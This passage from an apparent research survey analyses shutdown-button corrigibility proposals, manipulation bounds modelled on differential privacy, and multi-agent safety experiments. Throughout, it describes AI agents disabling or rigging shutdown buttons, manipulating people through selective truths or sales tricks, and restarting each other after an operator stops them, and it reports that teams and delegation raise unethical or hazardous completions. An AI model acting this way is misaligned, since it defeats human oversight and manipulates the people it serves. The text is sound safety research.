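This list allows a fault report to lead to a button press, as long as the agent doesn't make the report to cause the press. Under the paper's informal description of corrigibility, an agent should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers about it. The agent that refuses to spend 0.01 on a repair doesn't meet this standard, even though it has no incentive to tamper.

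Soares and colleagues are sceptical of adding penalties for deception to an agent's goal. If the agent still gains from misleading its programmers, the penalty gives it a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never looks for such methods.

### Paying the agent for what it loses

*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, adjusts the value of a stop automatically. In the version Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or not, and the agent acts again. Let *U_N* be the agent's normal utility and *U_S* a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent receives *U_N* if there is no press and *U_S* + *f*(*a*) if there is one, where

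*f*(*a*) = E[*U_N* | no press; *a*] − E[*U_S* | press; *a*].

In the worked example, *f* is 10 for an agent that leaves the button alone, so the value of a stop rises from 0 to 10.

This proposal compares the two branches of the agent's own forecast, with and without a press. The correction *f* makes the expected utility of the pressed branch equal to that of the other branch, E[*U_N* | no press; *a*], so the probability of a press doesn't affect the value of *a*. Because *f* doesn't depend on the agent's second action, the agent still maximises *U_S* after a press, and so stops.

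Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent obeys, sacrifices nothing to change the chance that the button is pressed, and otherwise acts as if it were certain that it never will be. The proofs assume that the agent maximises expected utility exactly and that *U_S* is satisfactory. Soares and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic, because it is unclear what shutting down means for a system halfway through constructing a building.

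An agent that acts as if no press will come violates the fourth desideratum. Suppose it writes the control software for heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt on command matters only after a press, so the agent won't accept even the slightest loss of *U_N* to do it, however heavily *U_S* penalises machinery that keeps going.

The agent may also arrange for its own button to be pressed. Suppose it receives utility 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if the coin lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the coin lands heads in every execution without a press. E[*U_N* | no press] is then 10, so the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. An agent without access to its button might commit itself in advance to destructive acts if it has bad luck, so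 that people would press the button in those cases.

The error resembles the associative reading of differential privacy. Conditioning on "no press" treats the press as evidence about the coin, although it has no effect on how the coin lands. *Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit to Taylor, maximises

E[*U_N* | do(no press)] + E[*U_S* | do(press)]

instead. Here "do" means that one sets the press from outside and leaves its causes as they were. The coin then stays fair in both terms, so the arm gains the agent nothing. The second term also gives it a reason to build machinery that halts on command. Carey and Everitt point out that it still has no incentive to keep people properly informed.

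### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn the same bias by trial and error. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it no reward. These interruptions give the robot an incentive to stay inside, although nobody intended them to change its task.

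Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own policy, its rule for choosing actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still becomes optimal for the original task. The test compares two uninterrupted continuations of a history that includes interruptions. One follows the policy the agent has learned, and the other follows the best possible policy. The difference in value between them must shrink to zero as the history grows.

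Whether this holds depends on the learning rule. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. A forced action therefore doesn't distort the estimate, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions are common. It becomes safely interruptible if it replaces each forced action in the calculation with one drawn from its own policy. Orseau and Armstrong also construct an idealised, uncomputable agent that satisfies a weaker version of the definition in every deterministic computable environment.

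The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration, so the proofs allow the agent to ignore some commands, provided the probability that a command takes effect approaches 1 over time. One schedule that works is 1 − *c*/ln *t* at step *t*, for a constant *c* of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of commands after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces this share, but the proofs of unchanged conduct still rely on the agent ignoring some commands while it learns.

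Orseau and Armstrong leave open the question of how an agent should treat scheduled interruptions. A robot that knows it will be off from two to three in the morning should leave its work in a safe state, whereas one that acts as if no interruption will come might start a delicate job at five to two. Requiring the agent to behave as it would without the interruption is therefore too strict. The forecast should affect how the agent arranges its work, but not how it treats the shutdown button.

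### Comparing only executions of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, restricts the agent's own preferences so that it may prefer one execution to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. The agent can prefer making ten paperclips before a Friday shutdown to making nine, but it has no preference between an execution that ends on Thursday and one that ends on Friday.

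Thornley argues that a competent agent with such preferences will also satisfy *Neutrality*: it never gives up anything to make one length more likely than another. He compares the agent to a customer in an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between any of the flavours wouldn't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

The worked example shows the effect, if we assume that finishing takes longer than an early stop:

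| Action | Value if the agent stops early | Value if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0 | 10 |
| Disable it | −1 | 9 |

Leaving the button alone is better in both columns, so a neutral agent leaves it alone. Disabling it was the better choice before only because it moved probability from the first column to the second, and a neutral agent doesn't count that as a gain. The argument requires both lengths to remain possible whatever the agent does. Thornley expects any competent agent to treat them as possible, because an agent that assigns probability zero to a length can never revise that belief.

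From Neutrality and a condition on choices among several options, Thornley proves that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly. Resisting is costly if, for each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at some length. Thornley thinks resisting is nearly always costly, because it uses up time and energy that the agent could spend on its goals, but he discusses two kinds of exception.

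In one case, the agent interferes with shutdown by accident. It may, for example, build its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Thornley proposes providing several ways of shutting the agent down. In the other case, the agent treats a successful act of resistance as evidence of its own power. If this leads it to expect finishing to be worth 12 after disabling the button, disabling is better in the second column and worse in the first, and Neutrality doesn't determine the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resistance, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power.

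A stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, makes the agent add up its expected utility at each length without weighting by how probable that length is. If the outcomes at each length are fixed, changing the forecast therefore doesn't change what the agent does. This can be wasteful. In Thornley's example, an agent can exploit, adding $1 to a user's account now, or invest, adding nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. If it values a dollar equally at both lengths, exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. That is sensible when the chance of an early shutdown is 1%, as Thornley assumes. But the agent would also invest if the chance were 99%, when the expected return is three cents from investing and a dollar from exploiting.

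Neutrality also rules out spending resources on a repair only to make an earlier shutdown possible. Designers could still train the agent to prefer executions in which it reports faults over others of the same length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a reward function for training such preferences. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues used this approach to train agents in gridworlds (small simulated grids). The agents learned to choose among lengths almost evenly at random while pursuing their goals nearly as well as possible within each length. This result supports the claim that training can produce these preferences in simple agents, but extending that claim to competent agents in the wider world still depends on Thornley's argument.

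### Whether the right command arrives

Obedience protects people only if they give the command when they should. Carey and Everitt therefore define *shutdown instructability* as a joint property of the agent and a particular human. A policy has it if it meets three conditions:

- It is *obedient*: P(stop | do(request)) = 1. The agent stops even if one imposes a request in a situation where the human would not have made it.
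- It *ensures vigilance*: given what the human has observed, they request a stop whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
- It is *cautious*: stopping the agent has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

Because of the "do", an agent can no longer pass by making sure that requests never occur, as it could under plain obedience. Caution is needed because a harmful agent could otherwise pass by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent does harm worth −5 but has made itself so indispensable that stopping it would cause a loss of 20. A vigilant human would let it continue, so the agent would pass if it only had to be obedient and ensure vigilance.

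Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy has a non-negative expected value for the human. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, the vigilant human requests it and the agent complies. The policy therefore does at least as well on average as stopping every time, which has a non-negative expected value because the policy is cautious.

Carey and Everitt also study Turner's proposal of *non-obstruction*, which compares executions where the human has different values. One replaces the human's values, changes their instructions to match, and runs the interaction again. The policy is non-obstructive if, for every replacement in a given set, the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for all replacements that don't make the human less vigilant.

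A policy can produce good outcomes for the actual user and still be obstructive. Suppose a chatbot manipulates the user into giving an instruction, works out what the user really wanted, and then does the opposite of the instruction. It can still shut down in exactly the cases where it should. But a user who simply wanted the chatbot to obey would get −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down, so the policy is obstructive.

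This approach lets the agent influence the shutdown decision, rather than isolating the button from it, as long as the human still requests a stop when one is needed. The agent may therefore report its own faults, but it may also manipulate people in other ways. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The human benefits on balance from letting it continue, so vigilance doesn't require the human to request a stop.

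The main obstacle is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true values. If designers could write down those values, they could have the agent pursue them directly and would have much less need for a shutdown switch. Utility indifference and causal indifference don't need this information. However, Carey and Everitt can derive shutdown instructability from causal indifference, and a weaker version from utility indifference, only by assuming that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant.

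### Putting the switch ahead of the task

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an *off-switch game*, in which the agent can bypass the switch and act, wait for a human decision, or turn itself off. The paper replaces the agent's single goal with five objectives, listed here from highest weight to lowest: deferring to the human, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task.

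The proof works by making the weights far enough apart. Waiting earns +1 for deference, and either alternative earns −1. Let *B* be the largest task value, positive or negative, and α₁ to α₅ the weights. The condition on deference is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅.

With *B* = 10 and weights of 22 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 1 for the task, the deference weight must exceed 42.5. If it is 43, disabling the button in the worked example gains 2 points of expected task value but loses 86 points for deference. Nayebi proves that, with similar conditions on the other weights, every optimal policy in a single round waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has minimal impact, and only then maximises the task value.

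The objective for preserving the switch compares two executions explicitly. Its value is

−|E[button works | the agent does nothing] − E[button works | the agent's actual move]|,

where the rest of the world carries on as usual for one step in both cases. Because of the absolute value, the agent loses points for any change it makes, including an improvement. If the button's battery is about to die, replacing it counts as interference. An earlier version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compared the result with the agent's current beliefs instead. Under that baseline, replacing the battery costs nothing and letting it die does, but the agent also loses points when someone else disconnects the button. Neither baseline rewards the repair of a button that is already broken, which Soares and colleagues expect of a corrigible agent.

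Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can do harm on average and that a beneficial one can resist shutdown. To guarantee that a corrigible agent is also beneficial, he assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the largest error over all possible histories, so the bound may be useless even if the learned objectives are accurate on average. If an adversary can modify the agent, no algorithm can decide in general whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, though Nayebi shows that one can certify safety over a limited number of steps.

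The truthfulness objective depends only on whether each statement is true. Among true messages with equally little impact, the agent picks the one with the highest expected task value, which depends on whether the human lets it proceed. If its task objective is wrong, the agent therefore has an incentive to mention the facts that favour continuing and leave out the rest.

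## Non-manipulation as a bound on influence

An agent that tells only the truth can still steer people by choosing which truths to mention. One could limit how much the agent's conduct changes what people decide, rather than judge its statements. Differential privacy sets a similar limit on how much one person's record can change the probabilities of an analysis's results. In auctions and similar procedures, this also limits what people can gain by trying to influence the result.

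### What a liar can gain

A *mechanism* collects reports from a group of people and chooses an outcome, such as a price. Participants may lie to get an outcome they prefer. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed that differential privacy leaves them little reason to. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, gives a short proof. Suppose the mechanism is ε-differentially private, with reports in place of records, and let *u*(*o*) ≥ 0 be the value of outcome *o* to one participant. Then

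E[*u* | lie] = Σ over *o* of P(*o* | lie) *u*(*o*) ≤ Σ over *o* of *e*^ε P(*o* | truth) *u*(*o*) = *e*^ε E[*u* | truth].

Lying raises the probability of each outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, so it raises the liar's expected utility by at most the same factor. At ε = 0.1, a liar gains at most 10.5%. As *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) explains, this holds for every non-negative utility function, so the designer doesn't need to know what the participants want. If *k* people lie together, the maximum factor is *e*^(*k*ε).

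Like the Miracle Theorem for leakage, this result can fail when values are negative, because the expected value can then rise from 0 to a positive number, and no finite multiple of 0 is positive.

Roth also discusses the natural objection that the theorem makes every report nearly optimal, not just the honest one, because it limits the effect of any change in a report. The answer is to add a step that rewards honesty. The mechanism chooses a price privately, then sells to everyone whose reported value is at least that price.

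Suppose 80 customers would pay 0.5 for a program and 50 of them would pay 0.8, so either price brings in 40. If the seller always picks the more profitable price, one of those 50 can make the seller choose 0.5 by reporting a lower value. McSherry and Talwar's auction instead picks each price with probability proportional to *e*^(ε × revenue/2). At ε = 0.1, a customer who values the program at 0.9 but reports 0.6 raises the chance of the lower price only from 50% to 51%. The lie also prevents this customer from buying at 0.8, so the expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

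### The same inequality for advice

To apply the inequality to an AI adviser, we can replace the participant's report with the agent's conduct, and the outcome with a person's decision. Let *x* be the situation, *c* what the agent does and *b* a baseline, meaning some alternative conduct to compare it with. The candidate definition says that the agent's influence is at most ε if, for every decision *d*,

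P(*d* | *x*, *c*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*d* | *x*, *b*) and P(*d* | *x*, *b*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*d* | *x*, *c*).

This definition of manipulation is constructed by analogy and is not an established one. If the inequalities held, McSherry and Talwar's argument would carry over. Provided the agent assigned no decision a negative value, its conduct could raise its expected value from the person's decision by at most a factor of *e*^ε over the baseline. This bound would hold whatever the agent wanted the person to decide, so designers wouldn't need to know its aims.

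The analogy is weaker in that the designer of a private mechanism adds the noise that makes the inequality true, whereas nobody adds noise to a person's judgement. Whether the bound holds therefore depends on how easily the person is swayed as well as on the agent, and the same message might satisfy it for a sceptical adult but violate it for a child. A bound on each message also wouldn't limit a whole conversation to the same ε, because the effects can accumulate.

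### A warning and a sales trick

Suppose a patient is about to take a drug, and the agent truthfully warns that the patient is allergic to it. Elsewhere, a shopping agent uses a psychological trick to sell a product. The last column gives the smallest ε that permits each of them:

| Conduct | Decision | Chance without it | Chance with it | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True allergy warning | Take the drug | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
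| Sales trick | Buy the product | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The warning divides the chance of taking the drug by 90, and ln 90 is about 4.5. For the trick, the larger ratio is for not buying, whose probability falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and ln(0.50/0.45) is about 0.11.

Any bound that permits the warning therefore also permits the trick, and would even let a seller raise the chance of a purchase from 0.01 to 0.90. With a bound of 0.11, the warning could lower the chance of taking the drug only to about 0.89, because the chance of refusing it starts at 0.10 and could grow by at most 12%.

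Subtracting the probabilities instead of dividing them still gives the warning a larger effect than the trick, 0.89 against 0.05. Good advice about something important often changes decisions a great deal. A trick can be profitable even with a small effect, since an increase of five percentage points across a million customers means 50,000 extra sales.

Published definitions of manipulation usually refer to how the influence works, not how much of it there is. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in language models, defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which can work through reasons a person can consciously evaluate. A usable bound therefore has to separate influence through good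 reasons from other influence.

### Varying only the agent's goal

One repair compares two agents that face the same facts and differ only in the result they are after. For all goals *g* and *g′*, it requires

P(*d* | *x*, *g*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*d* | *x*, *g′*),

where *x* now stands for the facts. An honest adviser warns the patient whether or not it wants to sell the drug. The chance that the patient takes it is 0.01 either way, so the warning needs only ε = 0. If the shopping agent uses its trick only when it wants a sale, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50, and it still needs 0.11. A bound of 0.05 would permit the warning and forbid the trick.

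Whether an omission counts as influence depends on which facts the comparison holds fixed. Suppose one sleeping tablet works in 15 minutes but leaves many users groggy, and another works slowly without side effects. An adviser that wants to sell the fast one mentions only its speed. If the comparison fixes the facts that the adviser conveys, it covers only differences in tone, order and pressure, so it misses the omission. If it fixes the facts about the tablets, what the adviser mentions changes with its goal, so the omission counts as influence.

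Fixing only the facts about the world can forbid influence that the user wants. A user may ask for the strongest case for a proposal and then the strongest case against it, and the two should affect the user differently. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking wants the agent's goal to influence them. Treating the goals the user has requested as part of *x*, and varying only the others, can handle both cases.

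This definition also permits manipulation that doesn't depend on the goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) points out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating internet text, even if their training doesn't reward them for influencing anyone. A model that adds the same false urgency to every conversation satisfies the definition with ε = 0, just as an agent that always cuts the wires of its off switch satisfies non-influence.

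### Choosing the baseline

Another repair keeps a single agent and looks for a better baseline. Suppose the allergic patient takes the drug with probability 0.9 if the agent says nothing, 0.4 after reading a neutral leaflet that mentions allergies, and 0.01 when fully informed. An agent might warn the patient, stay silent, or lie that the manufacturer has recalled the drug. Assume that the lie works as well as the warning. The bound then needs the following values of ε:

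| Baseline | True warning | Silence | False recall notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Neutral leaflet | 3.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| The informed patient's choice | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

With silence as the baseline, the agent is safest withholding the warning. With the leaflet as the baseline, silence also counts as influence, but the warning is still penalised more because it works better. Someone also has to decide what a neutral leaflet contains. Sometimes no neutral option exists. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that many more people register as organ donors when the form registers them by default, and a form with a default must either register people or leave them unregistered.

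Using the informed patient's choice as the baseline gives the right verdict on the warning and on silence. It also permits the lie, because the lie leads to the same decision. The definition depends only on what the patient decides, so the columns for the warning and the lie are identical under every baseline.

Under this baseline, an honest adviser can also appear manipulative because a patient is stubborn. If the patient hears the warning but still takes the drug with probability 0.3, the adviser meets the bound only if ε is at least 3.4. To apply the baseline, someone also has to know what the patient would choose if fully informed, which is close to the knowledge of a person's true values that shutdown instructability requires.

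A simpler baseline is the person's state before the conversation. Carroll and colleagues object that people change without any manipulation and that many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed.

### Removing the incentive to change someone's mind

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to influence a person instead of limiting how much influence it has. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to what it calls *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

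Ordinary training scores an action *a* by the return *U*(*a*, *Z_a*), where *Z_a* is how the delicate state develops after *a*. A *path-specific objective* uses *U*(*a*, *Z_b*) instead, where *Z_b* is how that state would have developed after a default action *b*. The agent gets credit only for what its action achieves by routes other than changing the delicate state.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. If the person's position is the delicate state and the default leaves them on the short route, that route scores 0 even after a push, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It responds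 to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

If a customer's beliefs and preferences are treated as delicate, the sales trick doesn't raise the shopping agent's score, because the score is calculated as if they had developed as they would by default. But the allergy warning doesn't raise an agent's score either, since it protects the patient only by changing what the patient believes, so an adviser whose job is to inform people would have no incentive to do so. Treating only preferences as delicate would restore the incentive to warn, but it would also reward the agent for creating useful false beliefs. It would require a clear boundary between beliefs and preferences too, which Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can easily draw.

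Removing an agent's incentive to influence users doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of article recommendations, where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions chosen without an incentive to change it are unlikely to harm it. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising, and an agent with no incentive to change the user's views would still recommend it.

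The objective also requires designers to estimate a baseline, *Z_b*. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally develops, or freezing the state at its current value. All three had similar effects in their simulation, though the default policy did slightly better. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the effect the objective uses, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

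### Penalising unnatural changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise the changes themselves, whether or not the system has an incentive to cause them. A recommender that optimises long-term engagement can profit by making its users easier to please. To detect this, they compare how much a user enjoys the recommended items with how much the same user would have enjoyed them without the recommender's influence:

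*D* = Σ over *t* of E[*r*(*x_t*, *u_t*) − *r*(*x_t*, *v_t*)].

Here *r*(*x*, *u*) is the engagement that item *x* produces in a user with preferences *u*. At step *t*, *x_t* is the item recommended and chosen, *u_t* are the user's actual preferences, and *v_t* are the preferences in the baseline. A large *D* means that the items appeal mainly to preferences the recommender has helped to create.

Ideally, *v_t* would describe a user who could see and process all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences changed. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who receives random recommendations. Their full method also uses the user's initial preferences as a second baseline, and it rewards items that appeal to the user under all three sets of preferences. They tested it on simulated users:

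| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards preferences that made them more predictable. Its recommendations would have been worthless to users with their original preferences. The penalty prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating preferences would increase engagement, so the result isn't evidence of how often real recommenders do this.

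The penalty applies to any departure from the baselines, as they acknowledge, so it also discourages harmless changes. For example, the recommender is penalized if a good recommendation leads a user to love opera. The part of the penalty based on random recommendations also misses harmful changes that those recommendations would have caused too. The method is hard to apply to an adviser, because random medical advice would be a poor guide to how a patient's views ought to develop.

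### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model changes people's minds. The study tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or between two health supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their view again.

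One group read information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one of these groups, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The next table covers participants who initially leaned against the side that the cards or the model promoted. It gives the share who switched, and the ε needed to permit the difference between the first and third groups:

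| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 0.4 |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 0.6 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.2 |

For finance, 65% of people (327 of 502) switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 35% (153 of 435) of those who read the cards. The effect on a decision about money was smaller. 62% of the people who talked to that model staked a bonus payment on the investment strategy they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

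All these values of ε are far below the 4.5 that the allergy warning needs. They are also group averages, because nobody can put the same person through the experiment twice. An average can hide a much larger effect on a few people.

Because the baseline cards were one-sided too, these results measure what a conversation adds to biased reading material, not what manipulation adds to honest advice. A more persuasive baseline also makes the model's measured effect smaller. The health cards, which presented the information as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards on other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the model's smaller effect on that topic. For finance, they suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details, which would be a benefit rather than manipulation.

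They measured manipulative means separately, using another language model to look for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. On public policy, at least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave only the goal. The size of an effect was a poor guide to how manipulative the model had been. The number of people who switched on policy or finance did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief.

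The cue counts are uncertain because the judging model, though 95% accurate on clear examples, was only 57% accurate on a set of harder cases.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran the model against simulated participants, this time using the same model instructed to help the participant reach a decision as the control. Manipulative techniques appeared in 1.9% of the control's replies, 22.3% of replies when the model had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. This experiment comes closest to varying only the agent's goal, and it suggests that a goal alone can make a model much more manipulative. It doesn't give an ε for human decisions, because no humans took part.

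### Where persuasion ends

Researchers disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes several of the disagreements. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional and covert, while Baron thinks it is enough to pursue an aim with reckless disregard for the means. Kenton and colleagues' definition refers to bypassed deliberation, and might also cover a harmless story that plays on the reader's emotions.

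Sources also disagree about when manipulation is harmful. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues count any deliberate attempt to bypass a person's reasoning as harmful in itself, even if it fails. A bound on influence over decisions can't rule out failed attempts, because they leave the decision unchanged.

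If covertness is what matters, a test could compare responses to the same message with and without disclosure of the agent's goal. A customer who buys only while unaware that the agent earns a commission was influenced by the concealment. But a patient who learns that the adviser's owner sells a rival drug might ignore a true allergy warning. The test would then count the honest warning as covert influence.

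Bengio and colleagues think measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. They discuss training models to protect users' autonomy or wellbeing, which again raises the problem of the informed person's choice. A lonely user may want a chatbot to keep talking late at night but may wish the next day that it had suggested sleep, and the model has to decide which preference to serve.

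## What the composition results predict for interacting AI agents

A limit on the influence of each message can still allow a large total influence over fifty messages, and an agent that stops on command may start again when it interacts with another agent. The composition theorems describe such effects for programs with exact specifications. Applying them to AI agents is always an inference, because the theorems assume components with proven guarantees, which language models rarely have.

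| Result for programs | Prediction inferred for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Some guarantees survive one-way connections but not loops | Guarantees should survive pipelines better than mutual exchange |
| Limits on influence add up | Many small influences can allow a large one |
| Removing possible behaviours can break secrecy | Making a random agent deterministic, or fine-tuning it, can break a guarantee |
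| Limits add up only if components are independent | Copies of one model may fail together |

### Two agents that restart each other

Server software often includes a watchdog, a program that restarts another program when it stops responding. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, work together on a long job and act as each other's watchdogs, each checking the other once a minute. Each agent stops at once when an operator tells it to.

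| Time | Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The operator stops A | Off | Running |
| 12:01 | B finds A silent and restarts it | Running | Running |
| 12:02 | The operator stops B | Running | Off |
| 12:03 | A finds B silent and restarts it | Running | Running |

Both agents have obeyed every command, and neither is trying to resist shutdown. B sees only that A is silent, so it can't tell whether A has crashed or the operator has stopped it. If the operator stops both agents between two checks, the shutdown succeeds, so a test that sends the commands in quick succession could miss the problem.

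Soares and colleagues' fourth desideratum, which *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls corrigible progeny, doesn't clearly exclude this. It requires any agents an agent creates to respect shutdown commands, and the restarted A will obey the next one. The pair needs a separate requirement that no agent may run for more than ten seconds at a stretch while the operators' latest instruction to it is to stop. A violates this soon after 12:01. A single log can show the violation, so the requirement is a trace property, but testing either agent alone would never produce such a log.

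Engineers could meet the requirement by having each agent check a list of the operators' stop commands whenever it starts and shut down if one applies to it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a small example to prove that approving agents one at a time can't always separate safe pairs from dangerous ones. Agent α₁ sends its partner the number 1, and α₂ sends the number 2. Agent β₁ does something dangerous only if it receives a 1, and β₂ only if it receives a 2. All four are harmless alone. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, a list of approved agents that permits every safe pair has to include all four, so it also permits the dangerous pair of α₁ and β₁.

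A stricter list could exclude every agent that some message can make dangerous. It would reject β₁ even for teams where no agent sends a 1, much as restrictiveness rejects some secure systems. Even that list may not be enough if the danger comes from combining abilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together when neither can reach it alone.

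### One agent against a team

Several experiments have compared a single agent with a team built from the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten consulting tasks and two programming tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting proposals, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers excluded all refusals.

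With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working in a team (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks but stayed at 0.142 on a task to build a news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent penalty for the two OpenAI models they tested.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data provided. The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program.

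The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop in safety, at 3 points, while the other four models had drops of 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on the other.

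On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, notice the missed cases and try to fix them. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

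Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave six models 49 hazardous tasks. Each model worked either alone or as a pair, in which one copy could delegate the task to another. The table shows how often the models carried out the task in full:

| Model | Alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
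| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |

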